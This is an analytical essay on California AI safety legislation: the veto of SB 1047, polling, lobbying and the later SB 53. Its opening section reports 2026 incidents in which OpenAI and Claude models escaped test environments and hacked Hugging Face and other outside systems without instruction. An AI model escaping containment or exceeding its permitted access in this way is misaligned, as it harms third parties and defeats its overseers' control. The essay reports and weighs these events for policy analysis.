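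In July 2026 OpenAI's models went further and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said this happened during internal cybersecurity tests, for which the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

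A 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a Politico report that the two models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, or about 3,500 a day. They also reached accounts on several other online services before Hugging Face detected them. Hugging Face said most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, which fits Midha's expectation that AI would speed up familiar kinds of attack. The incident fits less well with his dismissal of rogue models, because the two models left their test environment and attacked real systems without being instructed to, though they had not built a weapon.

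Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models believed they were in a simulation because their instructions said so, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. By November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

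These incidents were accidents, so they do not show that criminals had begun to misuse AI on the scale Anthropic feared in August 2024. They are better evidence for its July warning about AI acting on its own. They are also indirect evidence about misuse, because a model that can continue an intrusion for days without instructions could probably do the same for a criminal who asked. The criminal would first have to get past the safeguards that OpenAI had reduced for its tests, or find a capable model without them.

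None of the accounts of these incidents describes any deaths, or damage close to $500 million, so the incidents fall well short of a critical harm. SB 1047 might still have required a developer to report them if they had demonstrably increased the risk of one.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener thought the Hugging Face attack showed Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It also reported the state's explanation that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Whether Wiener was right depends on why the attack fell short. McCandlish blamed SB 53's reliance on a size cutoff of 10^26 operations. If the models were too small for SB 53, they were also too small for SB 1047, which used the same cutoff and added a minimum cost. If the attack instead had not done enough harm, Wiener's case is stronger,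 because his bill required reports of increased risk.

### Biology and the trial with novices

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. In May 2025, nine months after its letter to Newsom, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By September 2026, it was treating a later model as having reached its risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*.

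Anthropic has a higher threshold for help with novel weapons. In November 2026 it judged that its more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

These findings broadly fit the forecast, but Anthropic made the forecast, designed the thresholds and judged whether its own models had reached them. A company may also treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, so its decision does not prove that the model would enable an attack, especially since making a weapon requires practical skills that a written test cannot measure.

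Hong and colleagues tested practical skills directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The participants then worked in a real laboratory on tasks resembling the steps a virologist would take to produce a virus from genetic material.

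The AI models made no significant difference to the main result. About 5 percent of people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those without them. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have helped a good deal, made no difference or even hindered people.

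This is the best evidence here for the sceptics, because it measured what people could do and had a proper comparison group. It counts against the claim that models of mid-2025, about a year after Anthropic's letter, could turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist. Someone judging only by the models' knowledge of biology would probably have expected a larger effect.

However, the trial cannot settle the forecast. Only about nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the trial could have failed to detect even a fairly large benefit. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist might use a model's advice more effectively. By the end of 2026, developers had also released much more capable models, and eight months remained in the three-year period of Anthropic's forecast.

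### No catastrophe so far

By early December 2026, no publicly known cyberattack, biological attack or runaway model had clearly caused a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. Lofgren's claim that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties still held. This supports the sceptics less than it may seem to, because most people who worried about a catastrophe did not think one was likely in any particular year.

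If the chance of a critical harm had been 5 percent a year from September 2024, the chance of getting through the next two and a quarter years without one would have been 0.95^2.25, or about 89 percent. At 20 percent a year, it would have been about 60 percent. A quiet period of that length is therefore some evidence against a very high estimate of the risk, but hardly any evidence that the risk is negligible rather than 5 percent. The risk may also have risen as models improved, in which case the earlier months are a poor guide to the later ones.

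Precautions also complicate the comparison. Anthropic and other developers added safeguards as their models became more capable, which may have prevented some attacks. Sceptics could fairly reply that this shows voluntary precautions working without SB 1047. Supporters could answer that the escaped models got past precautions at several of the most careful companies.

The growth in dangerous abilities is much better established. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says that hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns". It cites models that had found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. The report is not entirely independent of the earlier California report, whose lead writer, Scott Singer, and co-leader, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked on both. Cuéllar had also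 since joined Anthropic. But the companies themselves had confirmed such incidents, so the evidence for them does not depend on the judgement of Ziosi and colleagues.

The four professors who wrote to Newsom in August 2024 had predicted that rejecting the bill would look more obviously mistaken within a year. Newsom had not come to that view by September 2025, when he signed a law with much lighter duties, but in November 2026 his office cited the escaped models when it recommended mandatory safety standards and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. He had written in his veto message that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and the incidents that prompted the new recommendations were serious but not catastrophic.

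## The polls, the veto and what they showed about political strength

In September 2024 both sides could show Newsom a poll in which Californians agreed with them, largely because the polls asked different questions. The bill's sponsors cited nearly 80 percent support, while the California Chamber of Commerce had a poll with 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against.

### How wording moved the answer

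The sponsors' figures came from two polls. The Center for AI Safety paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which put support at 77 percent in May. Economic Security Project Action, the national group behind Economic Security California Action, paid for a YouGov poll of voters across the country and published it in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The 80 percent in the title is the share who wanted Newsom to sign the bill, while 78 percent said they supported it.

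The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran three polls alone, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), and a fourth with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. Bold Decision conducted the Chamber's poll. Rosenblatt (2024), a partner at the firm, did not name the client in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
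|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | – |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | Late August | Californians | About 70% | – |
| YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | 78% | – |
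| AIPI with Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

David Binder Research described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. It gave no argument against the proposal. Four months later, YouGov used almost the same description in a national poll of voters, and the result differed by one point.

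Bold Decision and AIPI polled California about a week apart in August, and their figures for support differ by 37 points. Bold Decision's respondents first read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would set up a state agency to determine how companies could develop models, that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for ignoring "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. The question did not mention safety tests or any danger from AI. The bill still contained such an agency that week, the Frontier Model Division, but it would not have covered a small start-up unless the start-up spent tens of millions of dollars on computing.

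AIPI's July question included both sides' arguments, though it described the bill in its supporters' terms, as a law about safety tests and "appropriate precautions". Support seemed to grow over the summer, from 59 to 65 to about 70 percent. The first increase, of 6 points, may be due to chance, because the two polls had margins of error of 5.2 and 4.9 points, which gives a margin of √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points, on the difference between them. Opposition also rose, from 20 to 25 percent, as fewer people said they were unsure.

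After critics complained about AIPI's wording, its director, Daniel Colson, agreed on a new question with Ball. They published the results in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols and audits, create a state board and let the Attorney General sue. They also read the opponents' argument that it would concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The poll found that 62 percent supported the bill, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, and 25 percent opposed it.

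In a post on the veto, Mowshowitz pointed out that this 37-point lead was almost the same as AIPI's 39-point lead in July, so the earlier wording had probably not distorted the result much. That is a fair inference, and 62–25 is the best estimate available. But the opponents' case in the joint question was about open-source software and competition, which most voters have little reason to think about, whereas Bold Decision had asked about jobs.

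The lead also shrank as respondents heard more. When the pollsters set out further arguments, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48 percent to 33 percent. These questions differed from the first, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a well-funded public campaign could have made the bill less popular.

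Wording had a similar effect on answers about whether California should act at all. Bold Decision's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51 percent to 25. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. The two results are compatible, since many people would prefer a federal law but accept a state law if Congress did nothing.

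AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* also covered Anthropic's proposed amendments. Seventeen percent of respondents agreed that the state should hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, while 69 percent wanted it to enforce safety standards beforehand. Fifty-six percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division. Ten days later, Wiener removed the Division and restricted the state's ability to fine companies before harm occurred. He was trying to win over companies and legislators, and the poll gave him no reason to think that voters would reward him for refusing the changes.

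### How much voters cared

In AIPI's July poll, 47 percent said their state representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, while 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that representative and 16 percent less likely. Even these figures probably exaggerate the bill's importance, because the pollster had just spent several minutes asking about it. In an actual election, voters would also be thinking about housing, crime and the cost of living.

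Much of the support in the same poll was tentative. Of the 1,000 people surveyed, 59 percent supported the legislation, 52 percent thought Newsom should sign it and 47 percent wanted their representatives to vote for it. Opposition did not grow, but the share who were unsure rose from 22 to 38 percent as the questions moved from the legislation itself to what politicians should do.

AIPI acknowledges on its website that AI matters less to voters than other political issues. Mowshowitz, who wanted Newsom to sign the bill, also accepted the objection that most voters had not thought about SB 1047 and did not much care. Bold Decision reported that 87 percent of its respondents had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI recently, but did not report how many had heard of the bill.

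The sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September asking Newsom to sign. The callers cared about the bill, but they were a tiny fraction of California's more than 22 million registered voters. So Newsom could veto a popular bill without much fear of losing votes. The bigger risk to him was that a catastrophe would follow and voters who had never heard of SB 1047 would learn that he had vetoed it.

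### Newsom's message

Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He said he took seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry" and praised the Legislature's other AI bills, which he thought dealt with "specific, known risks". He criticised SB 1047 for choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He thought this would miss small but dangerous models.

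His second objection was that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a "high-risk" setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. By this reasoning, a small model that helps run an electrical grid needs more supervision than a large one that answers customers' questions.

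Newsom was right that SB 1047 would have done nothing about a hospital or power company that used a small model carelessly, but his description of the bill's burden was misleading. The bill would have required developers to test covered models and protect them against misuse, however customers used them. It did not set standards for each function, and a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under it, though the developer might have passed on some of the cost of testing.

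Newsom also thought SB 1047 was not based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how quickly they were improving. He pointed to work that might supply that evidence. The US AI Safety Institute was writing guidance on national security risks, and state agencies were studying AI threats to California's infrastructure under his 2023 executive order. Wanting evidence before choosing rules is sensible, but much of it belonged to the companies, and SB 1047 would have made them record their tests, hire auditors and report safety incidents to the state.

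Newsom conceded much to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

With that last concession, Newsom rejected one of the main arguments made by several of the bill's opponents. OpenAI and the congressional Democrats had wanted California to leave the matter to Washington. CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and in the same statement asked that any new policy "conform to national standards".

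### Did he mean it?

Newsom's complaint that the bill left out small models met with widespread disbelief. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he doubted "a single person in the world" held that opinion. Opponents had demanded that the bill spare small developers, and supporters had gladly agreed. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers, many of them small, but his veto message did not mention open source.

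Within an hour of the veto, Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had just criticised the bill for regulating only the largest models.

Alexander also considered a more generous reading from one of his sources, that Newsom wanted to regulate a model's applications. Under that approach, a legal software company that adapted an OpenAI model for paralegal work would bear most of the responsibility for safety. Like the academics who supported the bill, Alexander objected that such rules would not stop terrorists.

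Some opponents of SB 1047 also disliked the alternative. Ball warned that regulating uses of AI could burden everyone who worked with it. He cited Newsom's executive order, which already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Samuel Hammond, the economist who had come to see the amended bill as reasonable, predicted that opponents would regret rejecting a narrow law in favour of one that might cover every model.

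Wiener criticised the result more than the reasoning. In his statement on the veto, he said that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", since their voluntary commitments were unenforceable and Congress was paralysed. He also told KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that Newsom's office had not engaged with his while the bill was in the Legislature. If Newsom's main concern was that the bill covered too few models, he could have asked Wiener for a lower threshold months earlier.

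The best defence of the veto message is that Newsom conceded a lot in it. He committed himself to regulation and named experts to help design it. If he had only wanted an excuse, he could have said that AI safety was a matter for Congress, as nine members of his own party had. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed Newsom's agreement that developers should have meaningful safety policies and that someone should check whether they follow them. Mowshowitz thought Clark was being diplomatic, but Ball also believed that Newsom meant at least some of what he wrote.

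Newsom probably wanted some law on AI safety, since he signed one a year later. But that law also selected models by size and placed its duties on developers. So his objections that SB 1047 selected models by size and ignored how they are used cannot have mattered to him as much as his veto message suggests.

### Industry, persuasion and risk

Newsom's remarks are the best evidence of what worried him. On 17 September he discussed SB 1047 on stage at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He thought signing the wrong bills over several years could have "a profound impact" on the state's competitiveness, and called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical".

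There is strong evidence that Newsom feared for California's industry. He expressed this concern before he had to justify a decision, and he began the veto message with the state's lead in AI. The fear also fits his record of vetoing bills to require human operators in self-driving trucks, one in 2023 and another the same weekend as SB 1047. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that he was unlikely to sign a bill with so much local opposition, especially from the industry behind the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue.

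Mowshowitz looked at share prices to test whether that fear was justified. On the day of the Dreamforce remarks, the chance of Newsom signing fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting market Polymarket, but the shares of AI companies barely moved, either then or after the veto. Mowshowitz concluded that investors did not see SB 1047 as a serious threat to the industry.

This is some evidence against predictions of ruin, but it could not have revealed a modest cost. If investors had expected the law to reduce the value of the chip maker Nvidia by 5 percent, a fall of 26 percentage points in the bill's chance of passing should have raised the share price by 0.26 × 5, or 1.3 percent. Nvidia's shares often moved more than that in a day for other reasons. The share prices of large public companies also could not reveal harm to start-ups or open models.

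There is moderate evidence that opponents also persuaded Newsom on the merits. According to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), he was particularly concerned about a "chilling effect" on the open-source community, the argument Fei-Fei Li and the investors had made all summer. He said "I can't solve for everything" and wanted to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones.

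Newsom had also heard the other side. The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports his account of standing backstage while two leading figures in AI argued over whether he should sign. He said it was the sort of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". This may have been a joke, but it suggests he had no firm view of his own on the technical dispute.

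Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED an explanation that fits these remarks. Few people in Sacramento could predict how the law would affect the industry, so a governor who had heard many warnings might have considered a veto safer. That caution would have applied to the economy, not to catastrophic risk. The benefit of a good law might have been a disaster that never happened, while the harm from a bad one would have appeared within a few years and been associated with Newsom.

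### Donors, party leaders and the White House

Alexander preferred the less flattering explanation that Newsom owed favours to wealthy opponents of the bill. His main example was Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Alexander reports that Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against the 2021 recall and helped organise the technology industry behind Newsom. The Los Angeles Times confirms that Conway was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000.

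Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that Conway lobbied hard against SB 1047 and owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. These investments do not clearly explain his opposition, since Anthropic had cautiously favoured the final bill. Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand Conway's reasons.

The case is weaker for the other two investors Alexander named. After the veto, Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, praised Newsom's "leadership," and Garry Tan of Y Combinator, who had campaigned openly against the bill, said he was grateful. These statements show only that both men liked the decision. Neither Alexander nor Politico describes a private conversation in which either man influenced it.

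Newsom's ties to the industry were also personal. The founders of Google attended his wedding, and Marc Benioff, the Salesforce chief executive who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom. This is good evidence that the opponents had access to him, but the evidence that donations or friendships changed his mind is only circumstantial. Newsom has admired technology companies for decades and may have agreed with their owners without being asked to.

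That same month, he had also signed a law against "addictive" social media feeds for children over the objections of two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. He therefore did not simply do whatever technology companies wanted, though they may have had more influence on a bill that he thought threatened the state's economy.

Pelosi and the eight other House Democrats made the veto easier for Newsom to defend politically, but the evidence that they determined his decision is weak, particularly as he rejected their argument for leaving AI to Congress.

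The evidence that national ambition led Newsom to veto the bill is weaker still. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president. But KQED noted that Newsom's ambitions were presumably on hold, because Kamala Harris was then the Democratic candidate. Ambition also does little to explain the veto because it could have been a reason to sign. The YouGov poll suggested that the bill was popular nationally, and a future candidate might not want to have vetoed it if something went badly wrong.

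### What the lobbying filings show

CalMatters (2024) calculated that Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, the most by any organisation in a single quarter for a decade. That quarter included the final votes on SB 1047 and the veto. But California requires companies to report only their total lobbying spending each quarter, not their spending on each bill, so the figure doesn't show how much Google spent to defeat SB 1047.

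LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) reports that $9.75 million of Google's lobbying money that quarter went to two associations that advertised against bills to make technology companies pay for journalism. A little under $1 million went to all its other lobbying, which covered more than 30 bills and several state agencies. That was still over three times Google's quarterly average of $261,000 for the previous two quarters, and some of it was spent on SB 1047.

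Other opponents reported much less. Meta spent nearly $366,000 on all its lobbying that quarter. OpenAI first lobbied California officials in 2024 and spent nearly $140,000 that year, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz spent $300,000 on state lobbying in 2025, a company record, so it must have spent less in 2024. All organisations together reported nearly $168 million in lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2024.

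Although Wiener had reason to complain about Google's effort against his bill, he told LAist that it was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, described a "multi-million dollar campaign" by the industry. Both could be right, because the filings do not capture everything a company spends on public argument. But the filings do not support the idea that the opponents won by outspending everyone in Sacramento.

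### The bills he signed

Newsom signed many other AI bills that September. Press reports usually give the number as 17, although the list that Mowshowitz reproduced has 18 entries:

| Subject | Bills |
|---|---|
| Sexual images and child abuse material | AB 1831, SB 926, SB 981, SB 1381 |
| Election advertising and deepfakes | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 |
| Digital replicas of performers | AB 1836, AB 2602 |
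| Training data and labels for AI content | AB 2013, SB 942 |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 |
| Schools | AB 2876, SB 1288 |
| Definitions, privacy and state agencies' use of AI | AB 1008, AB 2885, SB 896 |

None of them required a developer to test whether a model could cause a catastrophe. SB 896 came closest by requiring the state's emergency services office to study the threat that generative AI posed to critical infrastructure.

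AB 2013, the law on training data, reveals the most about Newsom's reasons. It has no minimum size and no exemption for open models, so he was willing to place duties even on the small and open-source developers he had worried about at Dreamforce. But disclosing the sources of training data is a much lighter duty than preventing a critical harm, and AB 2013 did not attract the same opposition.

### Why the Legislature did not override him

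In August the bill had won the two-thirds majority needed for an override in the Senate, but not in the Assembly.

| House | Votes for SB 1047 in August | Votes needed to override | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 48 | 54 | 6 short |
| Senate | 30 (29 as first announced) | 27 | 3 to spare |

Another 16 Assembly members had not voted, so supporters could have reached 54 votes by keeping every aye and winning over six of them. But if the Republicans who voted for the bill had dropped out, 54 of the Assembly's 62 Democrats would have had to vote against their own governor. At most 46 Democrats had supported the bill in August.

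Even 54 ayes in August would not have guaranteed an override. The legislature had not overridden a governor since Jerry Brown's first period in office, more than 40 years earlier, although Democrats had held two-thirds of both houses for much of the previous decade. A governor can veto a legislator's other bills and greatly influences the budget, so members of the governor's party have good reason to let a veto stand. Some legislators may also have voted for SB 1047 more readily because they expected Newsom to stop it.

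The timing was also bad. The regular session had ended on 31 August, and a new Legislature would take over in December. Newsom had said he wanted another bill and promised to work on it, and Wiener suggested he would return to the subject in 2025. A new bill would need only a simple majority and Newsom's signature.

### Strength by arena

| Arena | Stronger side | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Supporters | Large majorities in both houses, but too few Assembly votes for an override |
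| Public opinion | Supporters, weakly | A lead of 62–25 on a question few voters would have raised themselves |
| Organised groups | Roughly even | Unions, actors and women's groups against business associations, investors and start-ups |
| Money | Opponents | Far greater wealth, though modest reported lobbying |
| Access to the governor | Opponents | Long-standing donors and friends, a well-connected lobbyist and Pelosi |

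Support for the bill in the Legislature was already declining by the end of August. Only one senator voted against it in May, but nine did three months later, after Wiener had weakened it. In between, the opposition had organised, and members of Congress had given Democrats a respectable reason to vote no.

The organised groups are the hardest to compare. The bill's supporters included established political players such as the Service Employees International Union, which had spent nearly $82 million on lobbying in California since 2005. Only the oil industry had a bigger spender over that period. But unions had a poor record with Newsom on technology. The Teamsters lost both of their truck bills, and Lorena Gonzalez, who led the state's labour federation, complained that his "favorite word is 'innovation.'" Labour's support could help a bill pass a Democratic Legislature but might do little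 to persuade Newsom.

The opponents' money may have mattered most as a threat. Politicians know what a billionaire could give to them or to a rival, and nobody has to report a donation that has not been made. Some of the money became visible in 2025, when Meta put $20 million into a new political committee to support Californian candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. It also spent at least $4.6 million on state lobbying that year, far more than in any previous year.

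Access to the governor mattered so much in 2024 because supporters needed a majority in each house and his signature, while opponents needed to block only one of the three. The opponents lost both houses but won when Newsom vetoed the bill, whether they persuaded him or he already agreed with them. The veto is therefore good evidence of their standing with him, but poor evidence that they were the stronger side across California.

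## Whether the same sides formed over later AI laws

Within two years of the veto, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws about catastrophic risk from AI. If the sides in 2024 reflected lasting beliefs and interests, they should have formed again over these laws. The safety groups and the venture capitalists mostly kept their positions, but OpenAI, Meta and Newsom changed theirs, some only after the bills had become much weaker.

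### Newsom's expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom named three people to advise him on a replacement: Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who led the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college. Li was a shrewd choice because she had opposed SB 1047, so the industry would find it hard to dismiss a report she had helped to lead. Newsom could hardly ignore the report either, since he had commissioned it.

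The group published its final report in June 2025. It recommended what it called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose their safety practices and outsiders have some way to check them. It largely left aside liability, which had caused much of the fighting in 2024.

Wiener had been waiting for the report. For the first half of 2025, his new bill, SB 53, contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. He added rules on safety plans and incident reports a few weeks after the group finished. At a hearing on 16 July, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had not voted for SB 1047, complained that the committee had been given about a week to review the new text. She supported the bill anyway, and told Wiener to study Newsom's veto message so that the governor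 could support the bill too.

Opponents also quoted the report, particularly its warning that small companies can build risky models. In a letter reproduced in the legislative analysis *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (Bennett, 2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups used this warning to argue that SB 53 should cover small developers' most dangerous models. They said this argument was consistent with their position on SB 1047, but the Chamber's 2024 poll had presented that bill as a threat to small start-ups.

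### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener had told a July hearing that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill."

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
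| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| CalCompute | Planning only | Planning only |
| Duty of reasonable care, with damages after a catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
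| Customer checks by cloud companies | Yes | No |
| Fines on developers | Up to 10 percent of the cost of computing power for a first violation, generally after harm or an imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

Anthropic had requested the 15-day reporting period in 2024, and the removal of contractors also matched one of its requests. SB 53's enforcement resembles half of Anthropic's earlier proposal, since the state can act before a disaster if a developer publishes no plan, breaks its own plan or misleads the public about it. SB 53 does not include the other half of the proposal, which was liability after a disaster.

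SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because a developer can be fined for failing to publish a document even if nobody is in danger. The trade groups objected to this, calling $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error. But $1 million is only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the penalties were relatively weak and wanted technically robust evaluations by third parties.

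Earlier versions of SB 53 had more of what Brundage wanted. According to Bennett, Wiener gave up independent audits starting in 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million, and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered in the amendments of 5 September. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that had caused harm.

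Adam Billen of Encode, formerly Encode Justice, told the Assembly privacy committee on 11 September that these amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. Wiener had complained in 2024 that Newsom's office would not engage with him. In 2025 the office helped decide the bill's contents, which made a second veto much less likely.

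The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 is poor evidence of how much support had grown, because it took place before Wiener added the safety rules, when the bill contained little that anyone disliked. The privacy committee's 12–1 vote in September is more informative because it came after the final amendments, but the same committee had passed SB 1047 by 8–0.

### Who moved in 2025

| Actor | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Movement |
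|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thought benefits probably outweighed costs, but did not endorse | Endorsed | Towards support |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then welcomed parts of the result | Softer after signing |
| Meta | Strongly critical | Called the law "a positive step" | Softer |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Did not testify; its trade groups were opposed | Less open opposition |
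| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical, with praise for some provisions | Little |
| California's labour federation | Supported | Supported | None |
| Pelosi and eight other House Democrats | Opposed | No comparable joint campaign | Unclear |

Anthropic made the clearest public change. On 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, praising its disclosure rules and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The company still preferred federal regulation but said AI progress would not "wait for consensus in Washington". Wiener's proposals had moved towards Anthropic's position at least as much as the company had moved towards his. Anthropic also wanted future rules to go further by requiring more detail about developers' tests and letting regulators update the requirements.

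OpenAI spent the summer trying to limit what California could demand. In August, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments in place of the state's own requirements. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". Property developers often blame CEQA for delaying construction. The next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the roughly 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures could become a patchwork that slowed innovation without improving safety. Jason Kwon had made much the same argument against SB 1047.

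After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, compared this with Meta's friendlier reaction but noted that neither company had openly championed the bill. Meta called the law a step towards "balanced AI regulation" in a statement that also appears in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. A company risks little by praising a law that has already passed, so these statements are weaker evidence of a change of mind than Anthropic's endorsement, which came while legislators could still reject the bill.

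Google's position is less clear. At the September hearing, the committee's Republican vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position. He replied that he could not speak for them. Trade groups including TechNet and Chamber of Progress spoke against the bill, so a company could let its associations oppose it and avoid a public quarrel with Newsom.

Andreessen Horowitz changed its position least. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, credited SB 53 with "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups, but criticised it for regulating how companies develop AI. Midha had made the same objection to SB 1047. McCune also thought the law's "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states to lead, Industry Insider — California reported. The firm argued that state AI laws could violate the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce, according to the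 United States Studies Centre in Sydney. It had also argued this in 2024.

The supporters changed less than the opponents did. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, but a newer group, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 for the Action Fund, now worked for Encode. A representative of the California Labor Federation spoke for SB 53 in July. Senator Scott Wiener's office again said that the legislation would codify the developers' voluntary commitments. This description was more accurate than it had been for SB 1047, because Wiener had removed most of the legal consequences that went beyond those commitments.

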